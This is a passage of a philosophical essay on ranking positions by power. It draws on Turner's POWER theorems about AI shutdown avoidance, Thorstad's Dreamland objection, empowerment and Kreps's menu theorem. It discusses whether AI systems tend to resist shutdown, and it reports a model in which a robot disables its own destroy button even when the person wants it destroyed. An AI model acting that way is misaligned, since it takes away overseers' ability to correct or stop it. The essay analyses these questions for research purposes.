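Treating all outcomes alike ranks A above B, but dividing the same outcomes more finely can reverse the ranking. Suppose A's holder has a ticket good for Oslo or Lima, and B's holder has one good for Crete, Rhodes or Corfu. If the outcomes are countries, with x as Norway, y as Peru and z as Greece, A offers two and B offers one. Counting destinations instead gives A two outcomes and B three.

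| Equal weights on | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Three countries | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Five destinations | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Five destinations, with B's island drawn by lot | 2/5 | 1/5 |

The first two rows describe the same pair of tickets. In the last row B's holder can't choose the island, so dividing Greece into three doesn't make B look more powerful. Splitting an outcome has that effect only if the holder can choose among the parts.

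The ranking also reverses with graded goals. If each item on the list has a value drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, A averages 2/3 on either list, while B's average rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

This works on any two positions that dominance leaves unranked. If B offers an outcome that A lacks, dividing that outcome finely enough gives B more outcomes than A. Dominance is less sensitive to how outcomes are described. C, whose holder can secure x, y or z, still dominates B after the split if C's ticket is also good for all three islands. If C's ticket is good only for Crete, C never really dominated B, and it only appeared to because the shorter list didn't distinguish the islands.

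We may not be able to settle the ranking by choosing the most detailed list, the one that leaves out the least, because there may always be a more detailed one. Oslo and Lima can themselves be divided into hotels, streets and café tables, and a list of hotels might put A ahead again.

### Bertrand's paradox

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the classic example of this problem in 1889. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three answers:

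- Choosing the chord's two ends at random on the edge gives 1/3.
- Choosing its distance from the centre at random gives 1/2.
- Choosing its midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4.

Each method gives equal weight to a different feature of the chords, either their endpoints, their distances from the centre or their midpoints. The instruction to treat all chords alike doesn't determine which feature to use. The same difficulty arose earlier with the value of a middling outcome, and the ticket example shows that it also arises with short, finite lists.

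### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a similar split against the argument that most AI systems would avoid being shut down. He takes Turner and colleagues' example of two rooms and a shutdown state, and replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep, and the agent can move between any two of them in one step.

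If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem used to rank the rooms above shutdown then implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour Dreamland. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent is very patient. A Dreamland of ten states, where the agent can stay in any of them, then has a POWER of 10/11, compared with 2/3 for the right room.

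Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the argument with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dream states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but if a large network of states can replace shutdown without changing behaviour much, we can't infer much from shutdown being a single state about whether agents will avoid it.

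The best reply is that the dream states are similar but the rooms differ much more. If every goal gives all ten dream states one shared value, drawn uniformly, Dreamland's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as shutdown's, and the right room again has more. For an AI that wants paperclips, counting one flock of sheep is much like counting another, and both are much like being off. Under most goals people worry about, the things it could do in the outside world differ far more in value.

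That seems right, but it is a claim about which differences between outcomes affect their value under a goal, and it doesn't follow from treating outcomes alike. Under a symmetric weighting, two dream states are no more likely to have similar values than a dream state and a room. The theorem does cover weightings that give the dream states a shared value, but it counts every rearrangement in an orbit, and in most of those the states that share a value are unrelated.

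The same point weakens Thorstad's easy remedy. Dreamland would attract only agents that care about something in it, and an AI trained to want things in the outside world might not. An AI that wanted to count sheep forever would also need someone to keep its computer running, and the model leaves out that need.

### Does the modeller choose the states?

Turner answers such worries differently, arguing that nobody is free to choose the number of states. He was replying to a commenter called Ofer, who imagined a student recording every action in a blog that no one reads. If the description of the world includes the blog, different courses of action never lead to the same state, and every state has the same POWER. In Turner's restatement of the worry, a modeller could also count one final state as a million states that look alike, and going there would then be best for most goals.

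In *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process), Turner writes that he used to accept this objection but now thinks it is wrong. Engineers who train an AI have to decide what it takes as input, such as camera images or Pac-Man screens, and what it can output. The way the world works then determines which states there are and how actions lead from one to another. Someone who says that being caught by the red ghost is really "5 googolplex" different states is making a false claim about the AI's input. Turner grants that if the claim were true, most goals would favour dying immediately.

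The same post appears on the forum LessWrong as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A commenter there, Adam, objects that the subjective choice has merely moved from the model to the design of the AI's input. Pac-Man could have only three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving. Staying alive would then offer no more options than dying. Turner answers that he doesn't claim there is one correct design. He says anyone who wants a prediction should consider the designs people might build and the goals they would give each, then apply the theory case by case. Adam expects the workable designs to agree on most things, because engineers want few states for simplicity and many for good performance.

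This answer works well for predicting what a particular machine will do, but it is less helpful for comparing positions. If two robots stand in the same room and one has a sharper camera, that robot's inputs distinguish more outcomes, but it can't do anything that the other can't. No engineer chose the inputs of human beings. Inputs also distinguish many things that no likely goal is about. In Turner's version of Pac-Man, the game-over screen shows the final configuration, so the AI could tell apart many ways of losing but would have a reason to distinguish only a few of them.

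### Goals about whole histories

Ofer's blog also raises the question of whether goals are about states. People often care how something came about. A climber may want to reach the summit without a guide, and a chess player may want to win without cheating. These goals are about histories, meaning whole sequences of events.

Rohin Shah has argued that once goals can be about histories, any behaviour is ideal for some goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reasoning, which is that an agent could have a utility function that rates the history it actually produced above every other. For example, a robot that bumps into the same wall all day perfectly achieves the goal of doing so. Having consistent preferences therefore doesn't by itself commit an agent to keeping its options open. This shows that there are goals for which options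 are useless, but not that such goals are common.

Turner goes further and argues that when goals are about histories that include the agent's own actions, the bias towards options can disappear for most goals. For example, suppose a machine presses a red or a blue button three times. If it presses red first, its screen goes blank permanently, but it can keep pressing. If it presses blue first, the screen shows the colour of each press. Suppose also that the weighting treats every item of the relevant kind alike and that there are no ties.

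| Goals are about | Possibilities after red | Possibilities after blue | Goals that favour blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last screen | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of screens | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| The sequence of presses and screens | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

With eleven presses, the middle row rises to 1,024 out of 1,025, and the other two rows stay as they are. Goals about histories can therefore strengthen the bias towards options or remove it, depending on whether they also cover the actions. The bias is sure to vanish under the following conditions:

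- Utilities attach to complete histories that include every action, or to states from which somebody could work out every past action.
- The agent has the same number of actions at every step, and the record continues even when those actions no longer affect anything else.
- Chance plays no part in what happens.
- The weighting treats all these histories alike, without requiring similar histories to have similar values.

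Each first action then leads to equally many histories. Swapping the utilities of the histories after red with those after blue turns any goal that favours red into an equally likely goal that favours blue.

Ofer and Turner disagree about how often the second condition holds. Ofer suggests that a security camera could serve the same purpose as the blog if its recording is part of the state. Turner replies that a destroyed robot no longer affects the recording, so the usual reasons for staying alive still apply. Only a log that keeps recording a destroyed agent's choices would remove those reasons, and he calls such a log supernatural.

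Ofer also points out that a deterministic world whose laws can be run backwards needs no camera because, with a few exceptions, its complete state already reveals everything the agent has done. A prisoner can move his muscles in about as many ways as a president can, so if goals distinguish every sequence of movements and all of them count equally, the two have the same power while both are alive. Combining the most complete description of the world with equal weighting therefore erases the differences that general power was meant to capture.

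Turner responds that the goals people would give an AI don't look like this. Suppose a modeller starts with goals about ordinary states and then adds a log of actions to the description. Each old goal carries over as a goal that doesn't depend on the log, and the agent behaves as before. The bias vanishes only if the modeller also spreads the weight evenly over goals that do depend on the log. Ofer finds it hard to believe that adding a passive log could make power less useful, and on Turner's account it doesn't, unless the weighting changes too. They largely agree about the mathematics but dispute which goals the instrumental convergence thesis is about. Gallow, whose results come up later, takes desires to be about whole worlds.

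### Weighting goals by simplicity

Both mention a possible solution, giving more weight to goals with short descriptions. Most goals that distinguish every sequence of muscle movements would have extremely long descriptions, so they would get very little weight.

Weighting goals by simplicity also limits the effect of splitting an outcome into finer ones. Suppose x, y and z each take 3 bits to name, and each extra bit halves a goal's weight. The x-, y- and z-goals then weigh 1/8 each. If singling out one of the three Greek islands takes 2 more bits, each island goal weighs 1/32. A scores 8/32 and B scores 7/32 (4/32 for Greece in general and 3/32 for the islands), so A stays ahead. Dividing z more finely changes little. If naming one of n variants takes log₂ n extra bits, the n goals together weigh exactly as much as the z-goal, however large n is, so B can tie with A but not overtake it.

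The length of a goal's description depends on the language. In a language with a separate 4-bit word for each of Crete, Rhodes and Corfu, each island goal has a weight of 1/16, and B leads by 5/16 to 4/16. Turner also doubts that favoring simple goals achieves everything Ofer wants, because some goals about the log are simple too. For example, a reward for beginning with a given short list of actions takes one line to write.

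The best-developed weighting by simplicity comes from a definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Like the informal definitions of power, this needs some way to decide what "wide" means. Their environments include the rewards, so each one combines a world with a goal. There are infinitely many, and Legg and Hutter observe that no uniform distribution can cover them all. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

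Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can't exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging agents across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal is even weaker for power, because Occam's razor is about which explanations to believe, and a goal isn't an explanation. If simple goals should count for more, it must be because agents are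 more likely to have them or because those goals matter more.

### How much the choice of language matters

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter measure length on a reference machine, a universal computer that can run any program. Switching to another universal computer changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a fixed program can translate between the two. This difference matters less and less to someone predicting a long sequence as evidence accumulates, but it can still change a ranking. A 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024, and a factor of 2 was enough to reverse A and B.

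*Universal Intelligence* acknowledges that changing the machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent, but says the effect should be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) later proved, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, how large the effect can be if any machine may be chosen.

Their main example is AIXI, an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same machine as the test. Changing only the test's machine can give AIXI a terrible score. Consider an environment that pays nothing for ever after the first action AIXI would take, and the maximum for ever after any other first action. The test's new machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight and shares the rest among all environments as before. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least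 0.999. The new test is as universal as the old one because no environment has lost all its weight.

Leike and Hutter also prove that for any behaviour a computer program can carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as you like. They further prove that an AIXI built with an unlucky choice of machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original test. That choice makes AIXI expect to lose all future reward if it departs from some fixed behaviour, so it never tries anything else and never learns that the expectation is wrong.

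The first construction carries over directly to power. If the language gives the z-goal a very short description and every other goal a long one, B beats A, though every goal keeps some weight. For any two positions that dominance leaves unranked, a suitable choice of language can put either one ahead. The result about AIXI's fear doesn't carry over, because it depends on an agent that doesn't know its environment, whereas goal-relative power assumes that the holder makes the best use of a position.

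Dominance can rank some positions by power, but it can't rank agents by intelligence. Leike and Hutter show that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. If two agents behave differently, they make different choices at some point, and some environments reward one choice while others reward the other. An agent takes only one path, but a position can contain every option that another contains. C therefore dominates B in every language that lists the same outcomes.

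A natural reference machine would solve the problem, and Müller tried to find one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. His example of an unnatural machine outputs a particular string of a million random bits when the input is 0, and when the input begins with 1, it runs the remaining bits as usual. The string's weight, normally about 2^(−1,000,000), rises above 1/2, while every other program gets only one bit longer.

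Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard for other machines to imitate. He imagined a random walk in which each machine imitates another, and hoped that the share of time spent at each machine would settle to a natural weighting. He proved that for the set of all machines it never does. Restricting the set can help, but he argues that any approach will leave at least one ambiguity, because someone can always rename the objects that the strings describe. Leike and Hutter point out that requiring a short translation to some standard machine doesn't help, because someone then has to choose the standard.

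This rules out a guarantee that covers every language, but sensible languages may still rarely disagree. If one goal takes a thousand bits more to describe than another in English, it will probably take far more in Finnish too. Simplicity can therefore support rough judgements when the margin is wide, but A and B are too close for that.

### What could make one description right?

Physical causes sometimes determine which description to use. In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that Bertrand's question has a definite answer if someone throws straws at a circle from a distance without aiming. Moving or resizing the circle slightly shouldn't change the probability, and only 1/2 meets that condition. Causes also determine whether the holder of B can choose an island or has to accept one at random. But they don't determine how different Crete and Rhodes are as outcomes, and nothing like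 the straw throwing settles how to weight goals unless we know something about how agents come to have them.

Another suggestion is to divide outcomes into natural kinds, which are categories that exist whether or not anyone uses them, such as chemical elements. This would rule out some contrived divisions, but also much of what people want, since winning at chess, owning a house and getting married aren't natural kinds. Even where outcomes fall into natural kinds, an agent may care about differences within a kind, such as how much gold it has.

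The concepts an agent uses are a better basis for listing outcomes, because its goals are framed in those concepts. They explain why three Greek islands might be one outcome to a traveller who only wants sunshine and three to another who collects islands. An observer may also know an agent's concepts without knowing its goals, as Turner's engineers know what their AI takes as input. But an agent can tell two things apart without caring which one it gets, as most people can with a scratched coin and a clean one. Two agents with different concepts would also need different lists, so a ranking based on one agent's concepts might not hold for the other. And a course in wine tasting would add outcomes to a person's list, and so count as giving them more power, even if they could open only the same bottles as before.

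## Does counting options avoid weighting goals?

On a simpler proposal, having more power just means having more options. We can then compare two positions by counting what their holders can do, without deciding how much any goal matters. The count still depends on how the list divides the options, as in the Greek islands example, but suppose everyone agrees on the list.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

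The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, examined what supports this idea. They ranked finite sets of options by how much freedom of choice each offers, using three axioms:

- **No choice.** All sets with just one option offer the same freedom.
- **Second option.** Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

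If the ranking is also transitive, it must go by the number of options. Suppose A's holder can secure x or y, while B's holder can secure only z. By the no-choice axiom, x alone ties with z alone. Adding y to x is an improvement, so by transitivity A ranks above B.

Sets of the same size always tie. Suppose there is a fourth option, w, and compare {x, y} with {z, w}. Since x and z tie, adding y to both gives a tie between {x, y} and {z, y}. Since y and w also tie, adding z to both gives a tie between {z, y} and {z, w}. So {x, y} ties with {z, w}. Repeating these steps gives the same result for sets of any finite size.

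Pattanaik and Xu call the counting rule "naive", so their theorem is as much a warning about the axioms as an argument for counting.

### The weighting behind the count

None of the axioms mentions goals, but the number of options in a set equals a sum over goals. For each option o on the full list, let u_o be the goal that gives 1 to o and 0 to everything else. A set S allows this goal a best score of 1 if it contains o, and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the best scores therefore counts the options:

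|S| = Σ max u_o(s),

where the sum runs over all options o on the list and the maximum over options s in S. For A, B and C the totals are 2, 1 and 3, which are their equal-weight averages of 2/3, 1/3 and 1 multiplied by three. Counting options amounts to giving equal weight to goals that each want exactly one option.

A defender of counting could reply that two calculations can agree without either depending on the other. That is fair if the count only measures how much choice someone has. But if it is meant to measure how well placed someone is to achieve goals in general, we need a reason to think that more options serve goals better. Equal weights provide that reason, whereas with unequal weights B can serve goals better than A despite having fewer options, as it does when the z-goal has more than half the weight.

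The no-choice axiom already puts a strong condition on how goals are weighted. The average score of a position with only one option is the average value that goals give to that option. If all such positions have equal power, all options must have the same average value, so a brand of tea must have the same average value as recovery from an illness. Many weightings meet this condition, including one that draws each option's value independently from the same uniform distribution, which also ranks sets by size.

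Counting also fails when there are infinitely many options, such as the combinations of rice and flour that a shopper can buy by weight for £10. The same two economists later considered measuring the volume of the set of options instead. With two goods, this volume is an area, which quadruples when the budget doubles. Measuring volume gives equal weight to regions of equal size instead of to each option.

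### Near-duplicates and dreadful options

A common objection to counting is that near-duplicates add little choice. A ticket to Crete or Rhodes and a ticket to Crete or Oslo each offer two options, but the second seems to offer more choice. The independence axiom rules out ranking the second higher. Rhodes alone ties with Oslo alone, so adding Crete to both must leave them tied.

Amartya Sen objected to the no-choice axiom. He imagined wanting to walk home from the office but being allowed only to hop on one leg, and compared this with being allowed only to walk normally. He has one option in each case, but he thought it absurd to say that he has the same effective freedom in both. Permission to hop also adds little for someone who may already walk.

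Philosophers disagree about whether freedom depends on what people want, but power here means the ability to achieve goals. An option that serves no goal adds no power. Leaving the option of hopping home out of the count therefore means giving no weight to the goal of hopping home.

### Counting attributes

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) takes similarity between options into account. It gives each attribute a weight and measures the diversity of a set by the total weight of the attributes that at least one member has. Their later handbook chapter, *Diversity*, illustrates this with whales, rhinos and sharks. Whales and rhinos are both mammals, so a set containing both counts that attribute only once. If being a mammal is the only shared attribute that matters, the diversity of a set of whales and sharks is the sum of their separate diversities.

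The same method can be applied to the travel tickets. A's ticket is good for Oslo or Lima, and B's for Crete, Rhodes or Corfu. Suppose each country is an attribute with weight c and each destination is an attribute with weight d. A's options then score 2c + 2d, and B's score c + 3d, so A leads if c is greater than d and B leads if d is greater than c. Taking similarity into account doesn't determine which ticket offers more, because someone still has to decide how much a new country matters compared with a new destination.

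These attributes are mathematically the same as all-or-nothing goals. Any set with a Greek destination has the attribute "in Greece" and also makes the goal of visiting Greece achievable. The diversity score is therefore a weighted sum over goals, including some that any of several outcomes would satisfy.

Nehring and Puppe show that the scores of all the sets uniquely determine the attribute weights, so we can recover the weights behind simple counting. With three options, the attribute that only x has gets a weight of 3 − 2 = 1, which is how much the score falls when we remove x from the full set. The attribute that only x and y share gets a weight of 2 + 2 − 3 − 1 = 0. So if all goals are all-or-nothing, equal weights on single-option goals are the only weights that produce these counts.

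Judging how different each pair of options is takes fewer judgements than weighting every attribute, since ten options have 1,023 possible attributes but at most 90 pairwise dissimilarities. However, Nehring and Puppe prove that pairwise judgements are enough only when the attributes have a fairly simple structure, as in a biological classification where any two groups are either nested or separate. Pairwise judgements also depend on weights, because in their framework the dissimilarity of x from y is the total weight of the attributes that x has and y lacks. Judging that Oslo differs more from Crete than Rhodes does therefore implies that the attributes Oslo has and Crete lacks have more total weight than those Rhodes has and Crete lacks.

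### Options a reasonable person might want

The economists Jones and Sugden offered another repair, which uses all the preference orderings that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's position. An option is significant in a set if at least one of these orderings ranks it above every other option in the set. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

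These two principles conflict with the no-choice axiom. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking home to hopping. If hopping is the only option, adding walking is an improvement, so having both ranks above hopping alone. If walking is the only option, adding hopping changes nothing, so having both ties with walking alone. Walking alone must then rank above hopping alone, but the no-choice axiom requires them to tie.

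Pattanaik and Xu later studied rules that count only the options some reasonable person would choose from a set. A set containing walking and hopping then counts as one option, and a set containing walking, cycling and hopping may count as two. But hopping alone still counts as one, because there is nothing else in its set to choose. A second version fixes this by also leaving out any option that every reasonable person would rank below something in the set being compared. Hopping alone then scores 0 against walking alone, which scores 1.

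As with Foster's collections of orderings, leaving a preference out gives it a weight of zero. The remaining preferences still need weights, and these rules count an option once whether it comes first in one ordering or a thousand. Suppose Ann may walk or cycle home, while Bob may only take the bus. Out of 100 reasonable orderings, 98 put the bus first, one puts walking first and one puts cycling first. Ann scores 2 and Bob scores 1, although nearly all the orderings rank Bob's option above both of Ann's.

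One could instead list the preferences that people in a society actually have. That would base the list on evidence but leave open how to weight the preferences. Kreps's theorem about menus works in the opposite direction, starting with a ranking of sets and deriving a collection of preferences that could explain that ranking.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a related measure in AI, called empowerment, in 2005. An agent's empowerment is the highest mutual information between its actions over the next n steps and what it observes at the end of them, across all ways of randomising the actions. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the observation reveals about the actions on average.

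In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. If the agent can observe which outcome occurs, A has 1 bit, B has 0 and C has about 1.6. So empowerment ranks these positions as counting does, with the same implied weights.

Empowerment improves on counting options when chance is involved. Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons, and both fill a screen with the same kind of random static. The agent can produce a vast number of observations, but its empowerment is 0 because none of them reveals which button it pressed. If instead each button produces its own result 90% of the time and the other's result 10% of the time, empowerment is about 0.53 bits. The sum of the agent's best chances of each result is 1.8, whose base-2 logarithm is about 0.85, so empowerment is no longer the logarithm of a plain sum over goals. Heitzig and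 Potham prove that, for one-step choices, empowerment never exceeds the logarithm of this sum. But it still treats all results alike, since swapping their labels leaves the score unchanged.

Empowerment also depends on sensors. A sharper camera can raise a robot's empowerment, and a robot with no sensors has zero empowerment, even if it can demolish a building.

The number of steps n is a further choice, which Turner and colleagues criticise as arbitrary. In one of their cases, the score alternates between odd and even n and does not converge as n grows. For example, suppose a shuttle must go from its depot to one of three stops and then return before going out again. After an odd number of steps it could be at any of the stops, which gives 1.6 bits, but after an even number it is always at the depot, which gives 0. POWER uses a discount rate instead of a fixed horizon. With independent uniform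 rewards, the shuttle's POWER approaches 0.625 as the discounting of future rewards approaches zero.

They also show that empowerment can miss how early choices limit later ones. Suppose a traveller chooses one of two stopovers, then goes on to one of two destinations and stays there permanently. In one network each stopover leads to a different destination, and in the other each stopover leads to both destinations.

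| | Empowerment after one step | Empowerment after two or more | POWER at γ = 0.5, uniform rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One destination from each stopover | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.62 |
| Both destinations from each stopover | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |

Only the second network lets every traveller combine their favourite stopover with their favourite destination. Empowerment is measured one moment at a time, so both networks get the same score. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a version covering whole paths could fix this. It would give the first network 1 bit and the second 2 bits. But counting whole paths can also bring back the problem of the prisoner who can move his muscles in as many ways as a president.

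### Helping people whose goals are unknown

Measures like these appeal to researchers who build AI assistants, because it is hard to work out what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed in *AvE* that an assistant should increase a person's control over their surroundings instead of guessing their goal. Empowerment is slow to compute, so they used a faster substitute based on how widely the final states vary when behaviour is random.

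*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) develops a version that works in more complex settings. Its assistant maximises "effective empowerment", the information that a person's action carries about future states, given how that person actually behaves. The assistant played Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human partner and scored 72, 8.4 and 91 in three kitchens. An assistant that tried to infer the partner's reward scored 60, 6.0 and 39, and one that acted at random scored 59, 6.0 and 69.

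So the assistant can be useful without a list of goals. However, the proof that raising effective empowerment helps people does rely on a weighting. Myers and colleagues assume that every state is reachable and that the person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution over functions whose values add up to a fixed total. This treats all states alike and also puts all goals on a common scale. For a sufficiently long horizon, they then prove that

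√E ≤ (β/e) · J,

where E is effective empowerment, J is the average reward the person achieves across those reward functions, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is about 2.72. Raising E therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the average reward. It doesn't guarantee that the average itself will rise, or that any particular person will benefit.

Using actual behaviour brings in some evidence about goals, since people tend to go where they want to be. But it also has the odd consequence that someone who always takes the same action in a given situation has zero effective empowerment there, however well things are going, because that action carries no information.

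Myers and colleagues also warn that maximising empowerment can work against what a person wants. A family that decides to have a child will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant shouldn't discourage that decision. An observer who knows what the family wants would give having a child far more weight than the lost holidays.

Heitzig and Potham think empowerment lacks a clear connection to achieving goals, so their own measure starts from a list of possible goals. They require every state of the world to belong to at least one goal on the list, but this doesn't determine the weights. A list with separate goals for x, y and z meets the requirement, and A then scores 1 bit and B scores 0. A list with just two goals, one that either x or y satisfies and one that only z satisfies, also meets it, but then A and B tie.

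Their measure does handle one thing that counting misses, which is that people make mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from k options, each of which satisfies a different goal, and is more likely to pick the wrong one when there are more of them. In their model, the person's power is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where β again measures how reliably the person chooses and ζ is the exponent that rewards reliable success. If both are 2, the best menu has about six options. Six options give the person 1.09 bits of power, compared with 0.63 for two and 0.65 for twenty. An assistant that maximised ordinary empowerment would offer as many options as possible.

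*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* used a small simulation to test a robot that maximised an earlier version of this measure. A locked door stood between a simulated person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot wasn't told which square that was, so it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Almost any weighting would favour this, since opening the door gives the person more places to go and takes none away.

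The weighting matters more when helping with some goals means blocking others. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most versions of their model, the robot leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently end its help with the person's other possible goals. It would do this even if the person wanted it destroyed.

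## What do theorems about choosing between menus show?

A measure like POWER starts with a weighting of goals and produces a ranking of positions. Some economists have instead started with a ranking and asked what weighting could produce it. They rank menus, which are sets of options from which someone will later choose one.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, give the example of a diner who doesn't know whether she will want salad or steak. Suppose Dana must book a restaurant today for a dinner months away. Steak is her favourite now, but she may want salad by then, so she prefers a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only steak. If she were certain to want steak, she would not prefer either restaurant to the other. Economists call her attitude a preference for flexibility.

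The restaurant corresponds to a position, and its dishes to the outcomes the position's holder can secure. Dana's taste on the night gives each dish a number, so it is a goal. She doesn't know her future taste, just as an observer may not know the holder's goal.

### Kreps's theorem

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, identified the rankings of menus that uncertainty about future tastes can explain. Take a finite list of items, and let a menu be any non-empty set of them. M ≽ N means that menu M is at least as good as menu N, M ≻ N means that it is strictly better, and M ~ N means that they tie. The ranking must meet three conditions:

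- **Complete order.** For any two menus, M ≽ N or N ≽ M, and if M ≽ N and N ≽ R, then M ≽ R.
- **Flexibility.** If M contains every item in N, then M ≽ N.
- **Lasting redundancy.** If M ~ M ∪ N, then M ∪ R ~ M ∪ N ∪ R. In words, items that add nothing to a menu still add nothing after the menu grows.

A ranking meets all three conditions exactly when there is a finite list of tastes such that the menus rank in order of

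V(M) = Σ max u(o),

where the sum runs over tastes u and the maximum over items o in M. A menu's value is therefore the total, across possible future tastes, of the value of its best item. The formula has no separate weights, because multiplying a taste's numbers by 3 has the same effect as giving it a weight of 3.

Suppose the possible dishes are steak, salad and soup, and Dana ranks the seven menus as follows, from best to worst:

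1. Steak and salad, tied with all three dishes
2. Steak and soup
3. Steak only
4. Salad only, tied with salad and soup
5. Soup only

One way to find tastes that produce this ranking starts by adding to each menu every dish that doesn't change its rank. "Salad only" becomes "salad and soup", and "steak and salad" becomes the full list. Each menu that still lacks something then suggests a taste for whatever it lacks. "Steak and soup" suggests a taste for salad, "steak only" for anything light (salad or soup), "salad and soup" for steak, and "soup only" for steak or salad.

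The weights come from working down the ranking. "Steak and soup" fails only the salad taste, so giving that taste a weight of 1 puts the menu one point behind the top. "Steak only" also fails the light taste, and giving that taste a weight of 1 puts the menu two points behind. "Salad and soup" fails only the steak taste, so a weight of 3 for that taste puts the menu three points behind. These weights already put "soup only" four points behind, so the fourth taste needs no weight.

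| Menu | Salad taste (weight 1) | Light taste (weight 1) | Steak taste (weight 3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak and salad, with or without soup | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Steak and soup | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Steak only | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Salad, with or without soup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Soup only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

These weights produce Dana's ranking, even if she never thought about weights. The same is true of anyone who ranks positions by power, provided that each position is a set of outcomes its holder can secure and the ranking meets the three conditions. They rank positions as if they had weighted goals and added up the results.

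This doesn't make any weighting privileged. Someone who ranks A above B and someone who ranks B above A can both meet all three conditions, and the theorem then gives each of them a different weighting.

Some complete rankings also have no such weighting behind them. Ranking positions by the goal they serve worst breaks the third condition, lasting redundancy. With the x-, y- and z-goals, a position that offers only x scores 0, and adding y leaves it at 0. But if the position also offers z, adding y raises the score from 0 to 1. A very cautious judge might accept this, so we can rank every position without weights if we give up lasting redundancy.

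### One ranking, many weightings

Dana's ranking doesn't determine her weights. Steak beats salad only if the steak taste has a weight above 2, but every weight above 2 gives the same ranking. A weight of 3 is 60% of the total, and a weight of 8 is 80%.

Even the list of tastes can vary. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, discuss someone who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Equal weights on the all-or-nothing x-, y- and z-goals produce this ranking, as in simple counting, but so do three graded tastes:

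| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First taste | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second taste | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Third taste | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the graded tastes, menus of one, two and three items score 3, 5 and 6, so longer menus still rank higher. The two lists share no taste, because every all-or-nothing goal involves a tie and no graded taste does.

Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers x for certain or an even chance of y or z, and an even chance of x or y is added. The new lottery is no use to any of the all-or-nothing goals, but it is worth 1.5 for the second graded taste, and nothing else on the menu is worth more than 1. Someone with the graded tastes would therefore value the addition, unlike someone with the all-or-nothing goals.

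They proved that if future tastes follow expected utility, as goals do here, a ranking of menus of lotteries determines which tastes lie behind it. If the list of tastes is finite, it is unique. A weighted sum also requires the ranking to satisfy an independence condition. If M ≻ N, then M mixed with any third menu R must rank above N mixed with R in the same proportions. Mixing two menus half and half gives a menu of lotteries, each with an even chance of some item from the first and some item from the second. A correction by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) added that the weighted sum also needs a stronger continuity condition than the original paper assumed.

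Independence matters because Kreps's theorem gives no evidence that people add up the best values. Dekel and colleagues point out that a ranking produced by multiplying some of those values together can also be represented as a sum, using different tastes. With lotteries, independence can distinguish adding from other rules. Judging by the worst-served goal, for instance, violates it. With just the x- and y-goals, x alone and y alone each score 0, so independence requires them to stay tied when each is mixed half and half with y. But mixing x with y gives an even chance of each, which scores 1/2, while mixing y with itself still scores 0.

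*Rationalizability of menu preferences* objects that this approach requires people to rank menus of lotteries as well as menus of outcomes. The objection is fair for diners choosing between restaurant menus, but it is weaker for power, because a position often gives its holder only a chance of success.

### Likely tastes and intense tastes

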